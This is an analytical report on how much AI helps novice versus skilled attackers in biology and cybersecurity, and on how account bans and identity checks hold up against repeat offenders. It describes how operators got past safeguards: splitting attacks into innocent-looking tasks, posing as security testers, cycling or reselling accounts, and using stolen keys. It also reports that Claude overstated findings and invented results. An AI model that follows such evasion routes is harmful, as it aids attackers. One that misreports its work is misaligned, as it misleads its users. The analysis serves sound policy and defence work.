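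Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate seen without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

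People with AI got further through the work. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, and 68.8% of them grew cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI probably helps modestly, but it may not help at all.

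Novices gain much more on computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, but the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study shows that AI can help a novice catch up with an unaided expert, but it does not show how much the expert would have gained from the same models.

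### Trials with trained people

Anthropic has tested people with doctorates, but only on written plans. In a trial it reported in April 2026, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet.

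None of the protocols was complete, and the best still had two critical failures. A procedure with two critical failures is no more usable than one with six unless the person carrying it out can find and fix the faults. A trained biologist is more likely to manage this than a novice, but the trial did not test it. Comparisons between the groups are also unreliable because the groups were small. People who used Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those who used Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread the work over four days instead of three.

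The June system card describes the test that comes closest to a small, expert-backed team. Anthropic formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user, and asked them to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and the least on acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had at least one critical gap. The teams rated the uplift themselves, and people can be poor judges of how they would have done without a tool.

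Another exercise compared specialists with generalists. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI expert, used Mythos 5 to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three teams with plant disease specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 for its September system card, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Every team had a model, so neither exercise measured uplift directly. But without AI, specialists would probably have done much better than generalists, so the near-equal results suggest that the generalists gained more from using it.

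All this evidence concerns planning. Chan and colleagues cite CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments, but their success with AI doesn't show that they would have failed without it. There seems to be no published randomised laboratory trial of AI assistance for trained people.

### Does uplift rise or fall with skill?

The exercises with generalists and specialists suggest that uplift falls towards the top of the skill range, but it may rise with skill among the least skilled. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and judge whether an answer is right, while novices may not recognise a mistake or know what to ask next. Chan and colleagues similarly expect people with basic university training in biology to benefit more than novices.

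Some of Anthropic's observations fit this idea. In September its STEM fellows, who were not weapons specialists, tried to design a new or enhanced biological or chemical agent with Mythos 5.1. They needed their own subject knowledge to get useful information from the model, and their plans were only marginally feasible, whereas plans that experts made with the model were largely feasible. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. These observations show that skilled people do better than others with AI, but not that AI helps them more, because they would also have done better than others without it.

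Other evidence points the other way or is inconclusive. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that this could be an illusion, since people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task. None of their participants had much laboratory experience, so the trial could not compare novices with trained people.

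The answer also depends on how one measures uplift. In the invented example below, an attacker must write a sound plan and then carry it out, and AI helps only with the plan. The last column shows roughly how many people a trial would need in each group, with and without AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Attacker | Chance of a sound plan, without and with AI | Chance of carrying it out | Overall chance, without and with AI | Gain in percentage points | People needed per group |
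| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 10%, 60% | 2% | 0.2%, 1.2% | 1 | 1,100 |
| Trained generalist | 30%, 80% | 50% | 15%, 40% | 25 | 50 |
| Leading specialist | 90%, 95% | 60% | 54%, 57% | 3 | 4,300 |

Uplift falls with skill when measured as a ratio: AI multiplies the novice's overall chance of success by six, the generalist's by 2.7 and the specialist's by less than 1.1. But the generalist gains by far the most in percentage points, which determine the number of additional successful attacks. The novice gets just as much help with planning as the generalist but can rarely use the plan, and the specialist hardly needs the help.

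The weakest assumption here is the novice's 2% chance of carrying out a sound plan. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on practical know-how as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Explosives and viruses require different skills, so the example is only indirect evidence about biological weapons. If the novice's chance were 10%, the gain would be five percentage points, still much less than the generalist's 25. However, novices could account for more additional attacks if they made more than five times as many attempts.

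### Why the usual tests miss this group

The example shows how a developer could test both novices and leading specialists and still miss the largest effect. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would almost certainly not detect the novice's gain of one percentage point. Specialists, if asked, might truthfully say that the model taught them nothing important. A trial with 50 trained generalists in each group would have a good chance of finding the effect.

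Anthropic's scoring of its expert tests has a similar weakness. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A 4 meant rare insights that few experts could provide, and Anthropic treated that rating from at least a third of the specialists as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the upper threshold. The median rating was 2, which meant specific help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Help that is a convenience for a specialist could have mattered a great deal to someone like Endo, who was working in a neighbouring field.

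Testing this group requires participants who have relevant degrees but don't specialise in the task. Some would work with the model and others without it, and all would plan and carry out laboratory work on a harmless substitute for a known agent. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise, and CSIS wants government agencies to help develop tests that compare novices, experts, organisations and states. Such trials would be expensive, because trained biologists cost more to hire than undergraduates and are harder to recruit for eight weeks.

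## Why the novice picture fits cyberattacks worse than biological weapons

A novice with a sound plan for a biological weapon still has to carry it out in a laboratory, where most would probably fail. Cyberattacks have no such stage. The attacker does everything on computers, and a model can write the code, run it and read the results itself. This helps novices, but it also helps people who already know how to break into networks, and often helps them more.

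| Feature | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the work requires | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information | Computers, software and information |
| How often people attack | Rarely | Constantly |
| How soon an attacker learns whether a step worked | Often days or weeks | Often seconds or minutes |
| How the harm arises | One success could be catastrophic | Many smaller successes add up, though a single attack can also be severe |
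| Who else asks the same questions | Relatively few scientists | A large profession that defends computers |

### How these differences favour skilled attackers

Physical work limits what a biological attacker can do with better advice, because a biologist with ten good protocols still has only one laboratory. A hacker can attack ten companies at once if a model carries out most of each attack.

Because cyberattacks are so common, criminals have had decades to build a market that serves beginners. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how hackers who once built their own tools began selling them and later rented out whole services. A novice could therefore get a lot of help before AI, which leaves less for AI to add. Hughes and colleagues studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found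 that low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. The people who did benefit from the tools were mostly already skilled, and used them for routine programming. Nobody is known to sell beginners a working biological weapon, so a model could make more difference to a novice trying to build one.

Fast feedback helps attackers of every level, since a model can read an error message and try again. But failed attempts on a live network can alert its defenders. In December 2025 OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that any defended environment would catch long brute-force attacks fairly easily (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). An attacker who can build a private copy of the target can fail there repeatedly without being noticed, but building a realistic copy takes skill.

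The large number of defenders makes it easier for skilled attackers to hide. Security staff routinely ask models to find software flaws and to write exploit code that proves the flaws are real, and a skilled attacker knows how they would word such requests. Novices can also be mistaken for defenders if they ask for one small step at a time. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study of ten models, found that the models rarely refused these step-by-step requests, even when they recognised the danger in a separate test. Refusing all such requests would block many honest security researchers.

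Most of these advantages come from speed and scale. In the invented example below, both attackers make ten attempts a year without AI, and AI adds four percentage points to each attacker's chance of breaking into a target. The last two columns show the results if AI improves only the chance of success, and if it also lets them make ten times as many attempts.

| Attacker | Chance per attempt, without and with AI | Break-ins a year without AI | With AI, 10 attempts | With AI, 100 attempts |
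| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 1%, 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Skilled attacker | 30%, 34% | 3 | 3.4 | 34 |

With ten attempts, AI gives the novice and the skilled attacker 0.4 extra break-ins a year each. With a hundred, the novice gains 4.9 and the skilled attacker gains 31, because more of the skilled attacker's extra attempts succeed. The limit described earlier on how much AI can help a skilled attacker applies to each attempt but not to the number of attempts.

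The number of attempts matters less for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because few groups could make more than one or two biological attempts, and the main question is whether one succeeds. A safety rule written for a single catastrophe can miss the cumulative harm from cyberattacks. A thousand break-ins costing $2 million each would individually do far less damage than the $1 billion incident mentioned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but together they would do twice as much.

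### The attackers in the cyber thresholds

The developers' thresholds partly reflect this. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six of its members. Several of these thresholds refer to zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) and exploits (ways of using a flaw to attack).

| Company | Attacker named | What the model would do |
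| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, for example with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work | Help find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | None | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
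| Meta | None | Break into a well-protected company automatically, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread losses through scams |
| Microsoft, High | A person of low to medium skill | Help carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | Help the first exploit major flaws, or the second use new strategies against well-defended targets |
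| OpenAI, High | None | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |

OpenAI's biology threshold for High capability refers to novices, but its cyber threshold at the same level refers to bottlenecks to scaling, which mainly matter to someone who already has an operation to scale. In the governance framework, the equivalent Tier 2 also requires substantial uplift to "small organizations". That is closer to a criminal gang than to a lone novice, although OpenAI doesn't specify the organisation's skill or budget.

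Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods. OpenAI's examples include advice that helps a campaign avoid detection for longer. A model could therefore help experienced criminals and stay in Tier 1, as long as it didn't remove a bottleneck to scale. Biology has a similar gap for experts who work with known agents.

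Developers use terms for skill loosely. Amazon describes someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyberattacks as moderately skilled, while Anthropic, in its lower biology threshold, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

The Frontier Model Forum sees agreement across the industry's thresholds on two main concerns: models that help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. It also says that the frameworks mostly focus on models lowering barriers for low-skilled attackers. But four of the six companies in its table name no attacker, so this description fits Microsoft much better than OpenAI or Meta.

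The Forum acknowledges that the frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled and well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI and pay more attention to international norms. It doesn't settle how to compare a small gain for many novices with a large gain for one capable attacker. The example above is a simple version of that comparison, and the result depends on how many novices there are.

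### What skilled groups have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) suggests that capable groups may get meaningful help from AI. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

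The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Human operators chose the targets, and the system split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The model looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, while the operators approved the most important steps.

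Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. If people do the remaining 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

The operators' skill still mattered. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. A trained operator can check such claims quickly, but a novice might waste days following up a reported break-in that hadn't happened.

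Later cases also show existing attackers working faster. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote any detected malware until it went unnoticed. New detection rules therefore hinder the group less. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

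Vulnerability discovery gives skilled attackers another advantage. Anthropic also describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them computing students, who ran AI agents around the clock to find flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents read the software, guessed where it might fail, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own laboratory. One part of this work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company, so the group resembles moderately skilled attackers more than novices.

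### What low-skilled attackers have done with AI

Some less skilled people have clearly benefited too. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills had used AI to make ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and was selling it. The same report covers a large extortion operation that used Claude Code.

Anthropic claimed in its September 2026 report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its main examples is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone and used stolen access keys to run Claude. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, broke into at least 14 of them, and built a searchable service for exposing people by name, with tens of millions of rows of stolen or leaked data. According to Anthropic, campaigns like this would have required many skilled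 operators a year earlier.

The case shows that one person can now do the work of a team, though that person may not have been a novice. The hacktivist built a scanner to find exposed keys, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and planted malicious code in victims' backups. Claude helped with much of this, and Anthropic doesn't say how capable the person was without it. The ShinyHunters cases are better evidence that AI can make up for missing knowledge. Anthropic says operators who used AI in this way often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the model.

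Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant fall in the skill needed to enter cybercrime in their forum data. They saw more effect from AI in fields that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. Both accounts may be right, because Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026 and studied ordinary forum users, while most of Anthropic's cases are more recent and all were chosen because they are unusual.

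A newer forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), also suggests that AI's effect on beginners varies. It divided discussions in a fraud community on Dread, an underground forum, into six stages of the crime. The two stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. Most of the discussion of AI concerned building capability beforehand. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common view that AI lowers barriers for everyone. However, forum posts don't record everything criminals do, and people may say less about the stages most likely to incriminate them.

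### Who misuses models for cyberattacks

The most detailed data on misuse come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have.

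Guru and colleagues found that technical skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28, after removing skill from the total to avoid counting it twice). The tasks people gave the model were more informative. Most used it to prepare, and 67% had it help write malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

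The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and medium skill using models during live attacks. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

These findings weaken the case for designing only against novices, but they don't show that experts gain more from AI. The scores measure how concerning each case was, not how much AI helped the attacker. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail so, like developers' records in general, it probably underrepresents the most skilled attackers. Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the accounts belonged to novices.

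Experiments allow a more direct comparison, although none covers the whole range of skill well. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, focused on lower-skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, it randomly assigned 157 people to attempt cyber challenges with or without AI. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

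*Script Kiddie Uplift* found a modest benefit on easier tasks. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. The biology laboratory trial had a similar pattern.

A competition run by the training company Hack The Box, which included much stronger participants, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time overall, and elite ones up to 4.1 times as many. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that weaker teams were in some cases 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck in loops that nobody corrected.

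In the competition, AI-assisted teams solved 3.2 times the share of challenges that other teams did overall, but 1.7 times the share among the best 5% of teams. The best teams would have solved many of the challenges without AI, so they mostly gained speed. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways.

### When the model needs little help from its user

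Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI as an assistant. If a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, the user's skill may matter much less. In the study of computer-based biology tasks discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work afterwards, but a cyber agent can carry out the attack itself.

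RAND's later work suggests that this change has begun. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI agents with human participants and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. This finding is the strongest argument for keeping novices in the cyber profile. However, it rests partly on how well the agents performed, and an agent that can complete a challenge won't necessarily help a beginner choose a target, stay hidden or collect a ransom.

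AI models have improved rapidly in tests of autonomous cyberattacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two cyber ranges, which are artificial networks built for practice attacks. One requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, and the other requires seven steps to attack an industrial control system. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them completed the corporate attack, but another model did so for the first time in April 2026.

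The institute also found that performance rose steadily each time it multiplied the computing power a model could use during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. Attackers with more money can therefore buy better results from the same model. This gives them another advantage over novices, unless the novices are using stolen access keys.

The institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing less than threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded even the faster projection.

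OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out a Critical rating, its highest, for its Astra model. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-defended operating system into full control. In a separate test on 20 recent browser flaws, it found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

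The Critical threshold describes what the model can do without human intervention, so it leaves out the user's skill. In principle, a novice who got past the safeguards could give Astra a broad goal and leave the rest to it. But OpenAI says the model needs "the right tools and access", which an experienced team is more likely to have. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to admit more defenders later.

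### The number of novices and the benefit to defenders

A developer could accept that AI helps each skilled attacker more than each novice and still design its cyber safeguards around novices, because there may be far more of them. In the invented example, the skilled attacker gains 31 break-ins a year and the novice gains 4.9, so novices account for most of the additional break-ins if they outnumber skilled attackers by more than about six to one. That ratio seems quite possible in cybercrime, where beginners need little more than a laptop.

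The ratio of novices to skilled attackers would have to be higher if skilled attackers did more damage per break-in. A novice might steal one shop's customer list, whereas one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. If skilled attackers did ten times as much damage per break-in on average, novices would need to outnumber them by more than 60 to one. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the real ratio or of the difference in damage.

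AI also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. OpenAI's Aardvark, a tool for this purpose, found critical flaws during private testing in late 2025. Such tools probably help most against attackers who depend on known flaws and ready-made scripts, many of whom are novices. Skilled attackers can look for new flaws instead, so they could cause a larger share of the remaining harm as defences improve.

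Basic defences can stop some very capable groups. None of the operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique, and even the state-linked attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access. But defenders benefit from AI only if they act on what it finds. A bank's security staff can install a fix within hours, while a small hospital may take months. Attackers will find the hospital if their agents can scan thousands of organisations at once.

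## Account bans and identity checks against attackers who open new accounts

When a developer catches someone using its model to plan a weapon or break into a network, it usually bans the account. The person can then open another one. How much a ban hinders an attacker therefore depends on the money, time and risk of exposure involved in getting a new, working account.

A ban normally follows several flags. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the classifiers log every request they block. If an account keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends it, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a staff member reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

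Developers have a good reason to wait for more than one flag before banning a user. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand of a scientist's requests, and the scientist sends 2,000 a year. A developer that banned at the first flag would have about an 86% chance of banning this scientist within a year. If it waited for five flags, the chance would be about 5%.

### The cost of coming back

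Two simple formulas give the price of getting around bans:

Accounts needed = requests needed ÷ requests per account before a ban

Total cost = accounts needed × cost of each account

Suppose an attacker needs to send 200 requests, the classifiers flag half of them, and the developer bans an account at its fifth flag. Each account lasts about ten requests, so the attacker needs about 20 accounts. The table shows what the accounts would cost at two invented prices, one for an account that needs little more than a phone number and one for an account that requires an identity check. All rows except the last two assume the same flag rate and ban limit.

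| Attacker | Accounts needed | At $1 and 10 minutes each | At $100 and 3 hours each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice who sends 200 requests | 20 | $20, 3.3 hours | $2,000, 60 hours |
| Novice who needs 200 answers, if each flag also blocks the answer | 40 | $40, 6.7 hours | $4,000, 120 hours |
| Skilled attacker who sends 13 requests | 2 | $2, 20 minutes | $200, 6 hours |
| Attacker who opens a new account for each of 200 requests | 200 | $200, 33 hours | $20,000, 600 hours |
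| Reseller who runs 20,000 accounts | 20,000 | $20,000, 3,300 hours | $2 million, 60,000 hours |

Without identity checks, bans barely slow the novice down. With them, the $2,000 cost would stop someone who has only a few hundred dollars, but the novice in the safety case has up to $30,000. The 60 hours would add a week and a half of full-time work. In the earlier example, where attackers had an average patience of 15 weeks and needed 20 weeks with an unprotected model, this would cut the share who succeed from 26.4% to 23.9%. If attackers had only ten free hours a week, the delay would be six weeks and the share would fall to 17.7%. Neither the money nor the time would hinder a state programme much.

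The price of a new account doesn't matter to a skilled attacker whom the developer never bans. If careful wording lowers the flag rate to one in ten requests, 13 requests produce only one or two flags.

### What a fake account costs

Many online services check new users by texting a code to their phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), the first systematic study of this market, tracks daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. COTSI's *Methodology*, the guide to the study's price index, lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell codes and puts the typical price at around 50 cents, so the $1 in the example is realistic for a phone check.

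The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
| --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. But even at the Japanese price, 20 accounts would cost less than $100, and an attacker can usually buy a number from a cheaper country. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see where a number comes from, which pushes operators of fake accounts towards local numbers, but other people don't see a chatbot user's number.

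Listed prices can understate what a working account costs, because some verification codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A buyer who pays for failed codes would spend nearly five times the listed price per working account with the first vendor. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Platforms have learned to block many of the virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk, but they struggle to tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

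OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that people generally don't need a phone number to use ChatGPT, though OpenAI may ask for one before they use its programming agent, Codex, in the desktop app. Developers need one to get their first access key, which lets them connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Each number works for up to three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*. Anthropic is stricter with ordinary users and asks everyone who opens a Claude account for a number from a supported location, according to its page *Verify your phone number*.

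### Who has to show an identity document

Identity checks on customers are often called "know your customer", a term from banking. OpenAI introduced them for organisations in April 2025. Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that the company wanted to reduce unsafe use and that the check would give developers access to its most advanced models. By October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* covered certain products, features, models and programmes, and involved a check on the business, the person or both. A customer who fails the check keeps their existing access.

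Anthropic followed with identity checks in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) described Claude as the first major chatbot to verify users with government documents and selfies. Anthropic asks for these when people use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks and for other safety or legal reasons, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. Under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July, a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged can also prove their identity as part of an appeal, as an alternative to outright suspension, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

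OpenAI also asks some ChatGPT users for documents, mainly to check their age. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), explains that OpenAI uses software to guess from behaviour whether a user is a minor. Adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with a document and a live selfie, and OpenAI learns only that they are adults. This protects their privacy, but OpenAI can't use the check to find out whether it has banned them before.

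Identity checks raise the price in the formula and also make each further account harder to get than the last. OpenAI lets a person verify only one account or organisation. An attacker can use their own passport for the first, but needs somebody else's for the second, which means finding an accomplice or committing another crime. A lone novice could find this much harder than paying $2,000. A team of five can verify five accounts with its members' own passports. A state programme can get its own government to issue genuine documents in invented names, although OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries.

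Identity checks also expose attackers who verify themselves honestly, because the developer or its contractor has their name and photograph before they do anything wrong. This exposure deters only people with something to lose, so it would matter little to an intelligence officer beyond the reach of foreign police.

A banned user needs only the easiest account to open that still gives them the capability they want. If a developer asks for a passport only after it has flagged an account, the user can abandon that account and open another with a phone number. Checking identity before giving access to a dangerous capability prevents this, as long as the same capability isn't available through an unchecked account, a reseller or another company.

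### How banned users have returned

OpenAI has caught at least one group a second time. *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) described a Russian propaganda operation, apparently run by a marketing company, whose accounts OpenAI banned in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's second report on "Stop News" (2025) called the operation "recidivist" and announced more bans. The group had also been trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools, so a ban by one developer may send some of the work elsewhere.

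Location blocks haven't kept such groups out either. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the users behind another influence campaign were in Russia and used VPNs to hide where they were connecting from.

OpenAI found that a Russian-speaking malware developer, whose operation it named ScopeCreep, signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. A rule that counts flags per account is almost useless against this method, because the attacker drops each account before it can accumulate many flags. Identity checks would be more effective. In the table, an attacker who uses a new account for every request pays $200 without them and $20,000 with them.

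These cases show that people return, but not how many, because someone who comes back with a new name and device may look like a new customer. Nobody seems to have published a return rate. Counts of banned accounts are also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since one person may control many of them.

### Fraudulent accounts on a large scale

The largest publicly reported campaigns had a commercial aim. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

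| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |

Anthropic attributed each campaign with high confidence, based on network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. TechInformed noted that none of the three had responded publicly by the time of its article, so the account is one-sided.

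The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, or more than 3,000 exchanges per account. At that rate, a novice with 200 requests would need only one account. The comparison underrates biology classifiers, because questions about pathogens often look more suspicious than questions about programming. But it does show that how long an account lasts depends mostly on how suspicious its requests look. A skilled attacker therefore benefits both from asking innocent-looking questions, which are flagged less often, and from needing fewer answers.

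Anthropic says the companies bought access through resellers, which run networks of accounts on its service and on other firms' cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

When an attacker buys access through a reseller, the reseller replaces banned accounts and spreads the cost over all its customers. The attacker pays a fee and may never learn that the developer has closed an account. The reseller can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts. If it sends 200 requests through 200 accounts, one through each, the classifiers in the example still produce about 100 flags, but no account has more than one, so the developer bans nobody.

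Identity checks are a bigger obstacle to the reseller than to a lone attacker. At the invented prices, 20,000 verified accounts would cost $2 million and take about 30 years of one person's working time. OpenAI limits how often one document can verify an organisation, but a reseller can still pay other people to verify accounts or use stolen accounts, so Huxiu's claim that the limits completely close off the trade in bulk accounts goes too far. The limits should still leave fewer accounts for sale and raise their price, including for novices who buy them.

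Attackers who use stolen accounts or access keys avoid the identity checks on new accounts, because the rightful owner has already passed them. The owner may also have a long record of harmless use. When the developer bans the account, the victim loses it, while the thief loses only the time or money spent stealing it. Asking for a new selfie could expose someone who has stolen a password, but software that uses an access key can't provide one. The French-speaking hacktivist described earlier has already used this method, running Claude on stolen keys.

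### Linking accounts to each other

Developers can respond by banning the person or group instead of the account. To do this, they look for signs that the same person or group runs several accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts.

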